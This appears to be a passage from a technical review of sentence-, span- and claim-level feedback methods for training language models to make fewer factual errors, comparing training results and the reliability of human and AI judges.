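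Some of these mistakes cancel out over many pairs. Suppose two biographies make 21 claims each and only one of them gives the right year of death. If each of the other 20 claims has a 70% chance of being true, the biography with the right year has the higher share of true claims in about 57% of such pairs and the lower share in about 30%. Leaving out ties, roughly two-thirds of the labels favour the right year, which is enough for a model to learn from, and Tian and colleagues' results confirm that ranking whole answers can work. But the other third train the model towards the wrong year, and that proportion rises as answers get longer.

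With sentence-level feedback, training can treat the true and false parts of an answer differently.

### How Mask-DPO works

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) label every sentence in a model's answers, then leave out of training the wrong sentences in preferred answers and the correct sentences in rejected ones. They draw 32 answers from the model for each question. ANAH-v2, a separate model built to find hallucinations, compares each sentence with reference material. A sentence counts as wrong if the material contradicts it or cannot verify it, and as correct otherwise. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest share the rejected answer.

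The change to DPO is small. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. The score $s$ in the DPO loss is therefore a sum with one term per sentence:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_i s_i(x, y), \qquad s_i(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th sentence and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Mask-DPO keeps only some of these terms:

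$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in C_w} s_i(x, y_w) - \sum_{j \in E_l} s_j(x, y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

$C_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the preferred answer and $E_l$ the set of wrong sentences in the rejected one. If the preferred answer is entirely correct and the rejected one entirely wrong, this is the ordinary DPO loss. On the two lives of Curie, the methods compare as follows:

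| Sentence | Correct? | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: born in Kraków in 1867 | No | Less likely | Less likely |
| A: two prizes, polonium and radium | No | Less likely | Less likely |
| B: born in Warsaw | Yes | More likely | More likely |
| B: won two Nobel Prizes | Yes | More likely | More likely |
| B: discovered polonium | Yes | More likely | More likely |
| B: died in 1935 | No | More likely | Left out |

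Masking corrects only one of the four misdirected pushes. Both of A's sentences stay in the loss because each contains an error, so their three true claims still become less likely. Masking would protect those claims only if A had put them in separate sentences from the errors. Gu and colleagues expect that labels for clauses or phrases would work better, but say that no available annotator could supply them. Masking a sentence is also weaker than penalising it, because the model doesn't learn from this pair that 1935 is wrong.

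### Masked against ordinary training

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. They tested it on 177 questions about other topics and on 183 prompts for biographies, a task that was not in the training data. The table also includes their version of FactTune, which uses ordinary DPO with labels from FActScore.

| Training | Test questions, graded by ANAH-v2 | Test questions, graded by FActScore | Biographies, graded by FActScore |
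|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary DPO, FActScore labels | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 23.4% | Not tested |
| Mask-DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

Only the loss differs between the last two rows, so comparing them shows the effect of masking. Masking added 9.1 points when measured by ANAH-v2 and 2.1 when measured by FActScore. Each gain is about a third of the total improvement over the untrained model. The rest came from training in which Gu and colleagues used the ANAH-v2 labels only to rank whole answers.

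FActScore's smaller figure is safer to rely on, because ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and graded the results. ANAH-v2 also counts a sentence without any facts as correct, so a model can raise its score by adding filler. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the trained model ends its answer about a Māori pendant with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!", while the untrained model's answer has no such line.

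The evidence from biographies is weaker. Mask-DPO beat FactTune by only 1.4 points, and the two methods used different labels as well as different losses. Without an unmasked run on the same labels, we can't tell whether masking helped on kinds of questions not used in training. The biographies also became shorter. The average number of wrong claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

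### Marks and corrections by people

Human annotators can mark the kind of error as well as its place. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, showed crowd workers an answer with the passages it should have drawn on. The workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, facts that the passages contradicted or did not support, and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and combined them in reinforcement learning. Leaving aside the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward is

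$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(x, y, j)$$

where $k$ runs over the kinds of error, $j$ over the segments of the answer, and $w_k$ is the weight of each kind. The model in training receives each part of the reward at the end of the segment that earned it. For facts, a segment is a sentence, $R_k$ is 1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and the weight is 0.5. If the reward model makes no mistakes, each of Answer A's two sentences earns −0.5. Three of B's sentences earn 0.5 and the one about 1935 earns −0.5. Here the false date counts against the model, even though it appears in the better answer.

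Wu and colleagues used about 2,800 marked answers to train the reward models for T5-large, a small and now very old language model. For comparison, the same workers ranked four answers to each question, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these rankings. When people checked answers to 200 test questions, they found fewer factual errors from the model trained with marks than from the one trained with rankings. Overall, they preferred the first model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

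This comparison does not isolate the effect of marking single sentences, because the workers also answered narrower questions, three reward models replaced one, and rewards came after each segment instead of at the end. Wu and colleagues isolated the timing of the reward in a separate test on toxic language, in which the same automatic scorer rated either the whole text or each new sentence. GPT-2's average toxicity score, counting only the most toxic of four attempts at each prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text, and to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. This result may not carry over to factual errors, because toxic phrases are easier to spot than false dates.

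A correction gives more information than a mark because it supplies the right text. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct about 1,400 answers by a model that describes images. The average answer had 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections, mostly to objects that were not in the picture and to positions and numbers. They used each corrected answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

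Such pairs locate the error even under ordinary DPO. If an annotator changes only the last word of Answer B from 1935 to 1934, the two versions are identical up to that word. The terms for the shared text cancel in the loss, and the whole push falls on the year. Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected words five times the weight of the others. They then had people look for hallucinations in answers to 146 prompts:

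| Training | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7% |
| Supervised training on questions about images | 65.1% |
| The same, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
| The same, then corrections with extra weight | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came from the supervised training, before the model had seen any corrections. The extra weight made a difference of about three answers, which could easily be chance. The 34.8% reduction in the study's abstract covers only errors about objects, and the reduction for all errors is 26%.

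Yu and colleagues also trained a model on rankings from another project. About 200 corrected answers lowered the hallucination rate as much as about 2,000 rankings did. But the rankings came from different annotators, who had judged different answers, so the format of the feedback may explain only part of the difference.

Annotators can leave the hard work of writing corrections to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had four annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in 277 answers based on news articles, reviews, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time. Each rewrite produced a preference pair whose two texts differed in one place, for a total of 1,303 pairs.

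Human judges then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers turned these judgements into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model trained on the single-step pairs was rated 1,634, the one trained on ordinary choices between two answers 1,465, and the untrained model 1,383. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the first model's answer to the second's about 73% of the time. The gap between those two models is only just statistically significant. A simpler method, which paired each original answer with its final rewrite, reached 1,612, too close to 1,634 to show which of the two methods is better.

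The annotators gave general preferences, so these ratings measure how much people like the answers, not how true they are. The rewrites also added text that the ordinary pairs did not have. CH-Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the marks alone, so the gain can only be attributed to the marks and rewrites together.

### Marks by models

Models can mark far more text than people can. For image description, *RLAIF-V* (2024) replaces human annotators with openly available models. On a test of whether descriptions mention objects that are not in the picture, the hallucination rates of two models fell by 81% and 77%. The larger model, with 12 billion parameters, was trained on labels from its own starting version. Both figures compare a model before and after this training, so they show the benefit of the whole procedure and don't isolate the effect of finer labels.

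A study of text isolates the effect much better. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, used reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions, with the model in training as its own claim checker:

1. **Answer.** The model answers a question.
2. **Split.** It divides the answer into sentences and each sentence into claims.
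3. **Check.** It reads passages from Wikipedia and gives each claim one of five labels: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. "Vague" covers claims that the passages do not settle.
4. **Weigh.** It rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.
5. **Reward.** A simple program finds the words in the answer that express the claim and places the reward on the last of them.

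The reward for a claim is $\alpha\, f \cdot |g|$, where $f$ is positive for a correct claim and negative for a false or unverifiable one, $|g|$ reflects how informative the claim is, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. An error about Curie's prize would therefore reduce the reward more than an error about a minor detail. A second reward for informative sentences discourages the model from generating answers with almost no content.

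In this method, the model checks its claims against documents instead of scoring its own confidence, so it can find errors even in claims it was certain of. It made little difference which model did the checking. When Wen and colleagues used fixed versions of the same model or of two other small models as the checker, average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 66.3% to 67.9%, compared with 68.6% when the model in training checked its own claims.

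To test finer labels, the researchers kept the checker and its verdicts but changed how they assigned rewards. One version added all the rewards into a single number for the whole answer, another gave one reward per sentence, and a third gave one per claim. The table shows the average share of supported claims per answer.

| Model and test | Before training | Whole answer | Sentence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
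| Llama-3.1-8B, average of three tests | 63.9% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three tests | 63.8% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies only | 48.7% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biographies only | 46.7% | 49.3% | 50.6% | 52.3% |

Accuracy rises in both models with each step towards finer rewards, and the training data did not include the biography task. For Llama, most of the improvement disappears when the same verdicts are combined into one number. No other study covered here makes as clean a comparison for factual accuracy.

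Some of the gain in biographies came from answering less often. Llama answered 88% of the prompts after whole-answer rewards and 79% after claim rewards, and Qwen answered 65% and 59%. The averages also give a short biography as much weight as a long one. If all of Llama's claims are pooled, 63% were correct after whole-answer rewards and 61% after claim rewards, so claim rewards gave Llama more accurate biographies only when each biography counts equally. Claim rewards did better under both counts for Qwen's biographies and for Llama's answers to the kind of question used in training.

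### Credit for the right words

The problem is harder for models that reason in writing before they answer. Reinforcement learning usually rewards them for a correct final answer, so a false statement on the way to that answer is rewarded as much as a true one. Several methods add a fact check for each reasoning step, but a step can mix true and false claims, as the second sentence of Answer A does.

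*FARCA*, a method published by Xie, Zheng and colleagues in August 2026, traces each claim back to the words that express it. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and finds the matching words. A small checker then compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia and returns a verdict $v$ between −1 (contradicted) and 1 (supported).

The training method, GRPO, draws several answers to each question and gives each an advantage $d$, which is positive if the answer earned more reward than the others and negative if it earned less. Ordinarily, every word in the answer receives the same $d$. FARCA replaces it, for the words of a checked claim, with

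$$d' = (1 - w)\,d + w\,v\,|d|$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, measures how far to trust the verdict. To find $w$, the method removes the sentence of evidence that most resembles the claim and runs the checker again. If the verdict changes a lot, it evidently rested on that sentence, and $w$ is high. If it barely changes, the checker may have been guessing, and $w$ is low.

Suppose an answer did well, with $d = 1$, but says that Curie won the 1911 prize in Medicine, and the checker returns $v = -0.9$. If $w$ is 0.8, those words get $0.2 - 0.72 = -0.52$, so training discourages them while it encourages the rest of the answer. If $w$ is 0.2, they get 0.62, so training still encourages the error, though less than before. The same rule may penalize pure inventions only lightly, because if no passage mentions the subject of a claim, removing a sentence changes nothing and the verdict gets little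 weight.

Xie and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and 8,523 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 across four tests of factual accuracy with their method and 23.6 with FaithRL, a rival method that gives feedback on whole reasoning steps. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 20.6 with their method and 18.4 with FaithRL.

Those comparisons reflect more than where credit is placed. FARCA also beat ordinary GRPO by about ten points on MATH-500, a mathematics test, although it treats mathematics problems in the ordinary way. Better factual training may help with mathematics, but some other difference between the runs seems at least as likely an explanation. In a narrower, more informative test, the researchers kept the claims, verdicts and weights but spread the average for each sentence over all its words. Qwen's score dropped from 25.4 to 24.4. Placing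 credit on claims instead of sentences was therefore worth about one point in this setting, and the researchers do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

### Time and noise

Marking an answer takes a person longer than ranking it. In Wu and colleagues' study, workers took about six minutes to mark one answer and the same time to rank four. CH-Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Their annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds to mark both and choose. Much of the time presumably goes on reading, which both tasks require. Both groups had the relevant documents in front of them, so these times don't include searching for evidence.

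Finer labels can also be noisier. Wu and colleagues' annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, so the researchers labeled factual errors by sentence. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, agreement on exact spans was negligible, while agreement on the better of two answers was moderate. They argue that the low agreement on spans does not matter much for preferences, since an annotator who failed to highlight a span might still agree with someone else's complaint about it.

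Missed errors matter more when the labels concern facts. Training treats an unmarked sentence as correct, so it rewards every false statement that an annotator overlooks. Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked most errors in assertive answers, and asking the same hurried raters to mark spans would not by itself make them check more facts.

Even quite unreliable marks can beat rankings. In the earlier example of two biographies with 21 claims, a perfect ranking favoured the wrong year of death in about a third of the labelled pairs. A claim checker that misjudges one claim in five would push only that fifth in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues' factual reward model misjudged 22% of sentences, and the trained model's answers still improved. The comparison assumes that the mistakes are scattered. If a checker always rejects true claims about obscure people, its mistakes do not cancel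 out, whether it marks claims or ranks answers.

Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the reliability of the verdicts deserves as much attention as how finely the answer is divided. When they trusted every verdict fully, by setting $w$ to 1, Qwen's average score fell to 24.4, the same as when they spread the credit over whole sentences.

### True claims that mislead together

Marking claims one by one assumes that true claims add up to a true answer. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give a counterexample. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football coach. The model described a single man who never existed, with the swimmer's year of birth (1936) and the coach's year of death (1970). The biography still scores 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

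Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and gave the models Wikipedia passages about them. They then proposed a stricter measure, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against that person's page. Human annotators scored 100 texts from each of three models both ways:

| Model | Claims checked separately | Claims checked as a group |
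|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama looks more accurate than Tulu when the annotators check claims separately and less accurate when they check them together. A developer who rewarded claims individually would have encouraged Llama's habit of combining true sentences about different people into one biography. The names were chosen to cause this confusion, so the gap would be much smaller for a typical list of people.

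True claims can also combine into a false statement when no name is shared. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link between them is false, and D-FActScore would not catch it. Ranking whole answers with a claim checker does not solve the problem either. A person reading the whole answer would notice the false link in the sentence about Tokyo, but would accept the biography of Dick Hanley unless they knew that two people had that name.

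Labellers who mark single claims also need to make at least one judgement about the whole answer. Wu and colleagues' design already includes one for missing information, which labellers can't mark in the text because it isn't there. A similar judgement could cover whether the claims fit together.

### When more pairs stop helping

Collecting more rankings of whole answers may not make up for how coarse those labels are. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of whole biographies ranked by FActScore. As they added pairs, the model's accuracy on biographies and other long answers soon stopped improving, and its accuracy on short factual questions fell steeply. Using pairs with a bigger difference in accuracy did not reliably help either.

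The researchers think a model learns little about any particular fact from a ranked pair of biographies. They compared the model's word choices before and after training and found that these had changed about three times as often in biographies as in answers on other subjects.

To make the lesson more specific, they broke the biographies into single claims and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true or false. Where it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, they paired a right reply with a wrong one. This gave 2,063 extra pairs for each of two models, which they added to about 2,700 pairs of biographies. The results with DPO were:

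| Model and training | Biographies | Other long answers | Questions with a false premise | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| Biography pairs | 87.4% | 62.4% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| Biography and single-claim pairs | 88.1% | 63.7% | 39.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Biography pairs | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
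| Biography and single-claim pairs | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% |

The single-claim pairs improved all four results for Llama-2. For Llama-3, they helped with both kinds of question but made long answers less accurate. Yuan and colleagues found the same split with the other four training methods they tried. Long answers became more accurate in all ten comparisons for Llama-2 and less accurate in nine of ten for Llama-3. Llama-3 also remained far worse at rejecting false premises than it had been before any DPO training.

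These extra pairs train a model to judge claims rather than write them, which may be why they helped more with questions than with biographies. When the researchers used DPO and added trivia questions about famous people instead of these pairs, the average score over the four tests was two to three points lower, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

Gu and colleagues had better results from adding data. Their model's score rose from 65.0% to 71.6% and then 77.5% as they went from a third of their topics to two thirds and then all of them, with three questions on each. With one question on every topic, which is the same amount of data as three questions on a third of them, the score was 69.0%, so covering more topics helped more than adding questions on the same ones. Masking may have contributed to the better results, but the range of subjects differed too. Yuan and colleagues'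 pairs were all about the lives of famous people, while Gu and colleagues' data covered 2,682 topics and their test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. A developer who can get only a few thousand marked answers should probably spread them over as many subjects as possible.

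## Whose labels are more often right

If two annotators both accept that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, they agree but are both wrong. Two sets of labels are enough to measure agreement, but measuring accuracy also requires a trusted reference judgement, so someone has to find out what is true first.

A comparison of 21 judge models illustrates how far the two measures can diverge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the same judges on MT-Bench, where the reference labels are experts' preferences between two answers, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. These are the results for five of the judges:

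| Judge model | Match with people's preferences (MT-Bench) | Match with the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

The five judges' scores differ by at most two points on agreement with human preferences but by 30 points on correctness. A developer who chose a judge for its agreement with human preferences could easily get one that picks the wrong answer a third of the time. JudgeBench includes many mathematics and coding problems, which a judge can work out, so even a score of 96% is weak evidence that a judge is right about facts it must know or look up.

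A judge's agreement with itself is an even worse guide to whether its labels are right. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts. But Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini about 63%. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time.

Measured accuracy also depends on the reference. Suppose a source labels claims as true or false and is right with probability $p$, the reference is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. The source then matches the reference with probability

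$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the reference labels are 90% accurate, a perfect source scores only 90% against them, while a source that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference scores 100%. The score also depends on which people the source is compared with. The survey *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

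### Crowd workers and an AI with a search engine

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) compared people and a claim checker on the same 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given real users. Three raters trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference.

The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for study participants. They had passed a filter for general competence but had not been selected for skill at checking facts. They could search the web while checking. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It worked much like the claim checker SAFE and produced selected quotations, reasoning and a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, dropped badly formatted runs, and used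 the most common verdict.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI with search | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowd workers deciding where its confidence was low | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to the crowd workers | 91.3% |

The AI was clearly better than the crowd workers at matching trained raters. An appendix gives the crowd's majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would cut the AI's lead over it from seven points to three. The scoring also put people at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they could answer that they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, which counted as a mistake, while the AI always chose between accurate and inaccurate.

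About five people rated each sentence. If each had been right 75% of the time and had made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Both figures for the real majority's accuracy are well below that, so the crowd workers tended to misjudge the same sentences. Some sentences are presumably harder for everyone, and a confident tone like Answer A's probably misleads many readers.

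Trained human raters produced the reference labels. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but they must contain some mistakes. If the mistakes were random and affected 5% of sentences, the AI's true accuracy would be about 92% and a single crowd worker's about 78%, so the AI's lead would be larger than measured. The measured lead would also be too small if the trained raters shared mistakes with crowd workers, but too large if they shared mistakes with the AI. The latter is possible because the AI had learned from human demonstrations, though from a different group of people.

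Trained raters with plenty of time may well be more accurate than the AI. This study can't test that, because their verdicts define what counts as correct.

### Dividing the work by confidence

The AI's confidence was the share of its usable runs that gave the most common verdict. With two possible verdicts, confidence could range from 50% to 100%. Confidence tracked accuracy fairly well, so the researchers could use it to decide which sentences to pass to people.

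They gave the crowd the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd's majority vote 71.3%. On the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92% of the time. Handing over 15% of the sentences therefore raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The method works because people and the AI find different sentences difficult. People did worse on the 280 sentences than on the full set, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. The method also needs a confidence score that is low when the AI's verdict is doubtful. If the AI finds the same misleading web page in all 50 runs, its confidence will be high and nobody will review the mistake. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

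### Why verdicts misled the raters

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences, both overall and split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
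| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The other figures in the row explain the last one. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, and the overall gain over no assistance was not statistically significant. Showing people only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

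Raters who see the AI's verdict can stop checking for themselves, and a fluent explanation can support a wrong verdict as easily as a right one. Raters who see only a quotation from a source have to decide what it proves, so the quotation can be useful even when the AI has misread it. For example, if the AI found a page that gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw but approved the answer "Kraków", a rater who saw only the page would probably notice the error, while one who saw the approval first might not read the page.

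Raters who saw the AI's output relied on it too much, even though they had been told in several places that it could mislead them. The researchers also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their labels were right. With the bonus, the accuracy of raters who worked without AI help rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance, and raters who saw the AI's verdicts still followed wrong ones. Another group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This prevented over-reliance, but accuracy was no better than without help, perhaps because people ignored such long outputs.

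In a later round with the same pool of raters, the benefit of quotations disappeared. Unassisted individuals now scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult ones they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier group scored with quotations. They had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's selection added little. But the AI's mistakes misled raters as much as before, and accuracy fell to 70.0% when raters saw everything, including its verdicts and confidence.

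The 91.3% in the first table came from a round open to everyone who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the gain over 89.3%. In the later round, combining the AI with practised raters who had no assistance gave 90.3%. A developer can therefore expect about 90% from combining the AI with practised raters, whether or not they see its evidence. For newcomers, it makes sense to show quotations and hide the verdict.

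### Choosing the more factual of two answers

Preference training usually needs a choice between two answers, which is a different task from judging a single sentence. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), at Apple and the University of Cambridge, tested this kind of choice in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions that call for long factual replies. The researchers then changed one to three names, dates or numbers in one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other. They therefore knew in advance which answer was better, at least with respect to the planted errors.

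| Source of the labels | Chose the answer without planted errors |
|---|---|
| People, when they did not call a tie | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, with fact-checking tool | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, with fact-checking tool | 80% |

The tool, an adapted version of SAFE, raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points with the simple prompt but by only two with the detailed one. One of the instructions in the detailed prompt was for GPT-4o to write its own answer first for comparison, and this alone accounted for most of the improvement. With 100 pairs, a difference of two or three points is too small to show that the tool added anything to a good prompt.

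People called a tie in 18% of cases. If a coin toss had settled those ties, people would have been right about 72% of the time. The annotators were not experts, and quick readers tend to miss errors planted in fluent text. Findeis and colleagues note that SAFE's developers reported a similar result in 2024, when their system sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o only web search and a tool for running code, its accuracy did not improve noticeably. The model also needed explicit steps for splitting an answer into claims and checking each one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably need less guidance.

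OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated grader with web access that looks for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than people did. OpenAI presents the grader as an evaluation tool and does not say that it supplied a reward in training.

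Inspecting disagreements is an efficient way to compare two sources. Where two sources both call a claim true or both call it false, they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements affect the gap between them:

$$a_1 - a_2 = d\,(2w - 1)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two sources' accuracies, $d$ is the share of claims on which they disagree, and $w$ is the share of those disagreements in which source 1 is right. With $d = 0.25$, a grader that was right in 70% of the disagreements would be ten percentage points more accurate than the people. OpenAI does not report $w$. A grader that flags more claims will usually catch more real errors, but it may also raise more false alarms, which would lower $w$. The result suggests that the grader is better than the people OpenAI used, but does not show by how much.

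### Judges that do not know the answer

An average can hide the cases where a judge is least reliable. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could recognise correct answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Six models answered 200 questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer using a correct reference answer. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no clear verdict.

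Judge models then chose the better answer from each pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge and reference answer in its prompt | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 0.51 | 0.28 |
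| GPT-4o, its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, its own answer | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, written by a person | 0.91 | 0.80 |

A judge's own answer helps when it is right, but when it is wrong the judge does little better than chance, because it favors whichever answer resembles its mistake. This limits the benefit of the detailed prompt in the Apple study, which has GPT-4o write its own answer first. Doing so should help GPT-4o judge questions it can answer correctly, but could make its judgments worse on obscure facts. Factual errors are concentrated among obscure facts, so a judge that does well on average may do poorly on the claims that matter most for training. The values for questions the judge had answered wrongly are imprecise, with margins of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, but the pattern holds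 for both models.

Giving the judge a correct reference answer nearly closes the gap and can even compensate for a much weaker judge. When marking single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 using its own answers as references. When comparing pairs of answers, however, GPT-4o did better with its own references, reaching 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56 with human ones.

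The reference can come from a model, but it has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as references and 0.69 with human answers. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Agreement fell to 0.21 with subtly wrong references, but did not fall with references for unrelated questions.

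Claim checkers probably have the same weakness. A page that gives the wrong birthplace for Curie could be worse than no page when checking a claim about her, whereas a page about another physicist would make little difference. Wrong references are not rare. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent.

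### The same judge with different instructions

Even a capable judge with a correct reference can produce bad labels if it applies the wrong test. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), three small models each answered 300 questions. One person, who could consult outside sources, labelled all 900 answers for factual errors. Seven judge models then labelled the same answers using short reference answers.

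One instruction to the judge was to mark an answer as a hallucination if the reference did not support everything in it. The other was to do so only if the answer contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim. If the question is where Marie Curie was born and the reference is "Warsaw", the correct answer "Warsaw, in 1867" fails under the first instruction, because the reference doesn't mention the year, but passes under the second.

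The person found 499 of the answers correct and 401 hallucinated. Adding up the results for the three small models gives the following totals for four of the judges:

| Judge and instruction | Labels that match the person's | Correct answers marked as hallucinated | Hallucinated answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support | 57% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual error | 86% | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini, support | 70% | 255 | 15 |
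| GPT-5-mini, factual error | 86% | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support | 86% | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual error | 88% | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, support | 64% | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual error | 68% | 26 | 260 |

With the first instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 evidently interpreted it more loosely and did far better. With the second instruction, the two models performed almost equally well, so the gap under the first was due more to differences in interpretation than to differences in knowledge. The researchers also varied the length and structure of the instructions separately, and found that the improvement came from the change of test.

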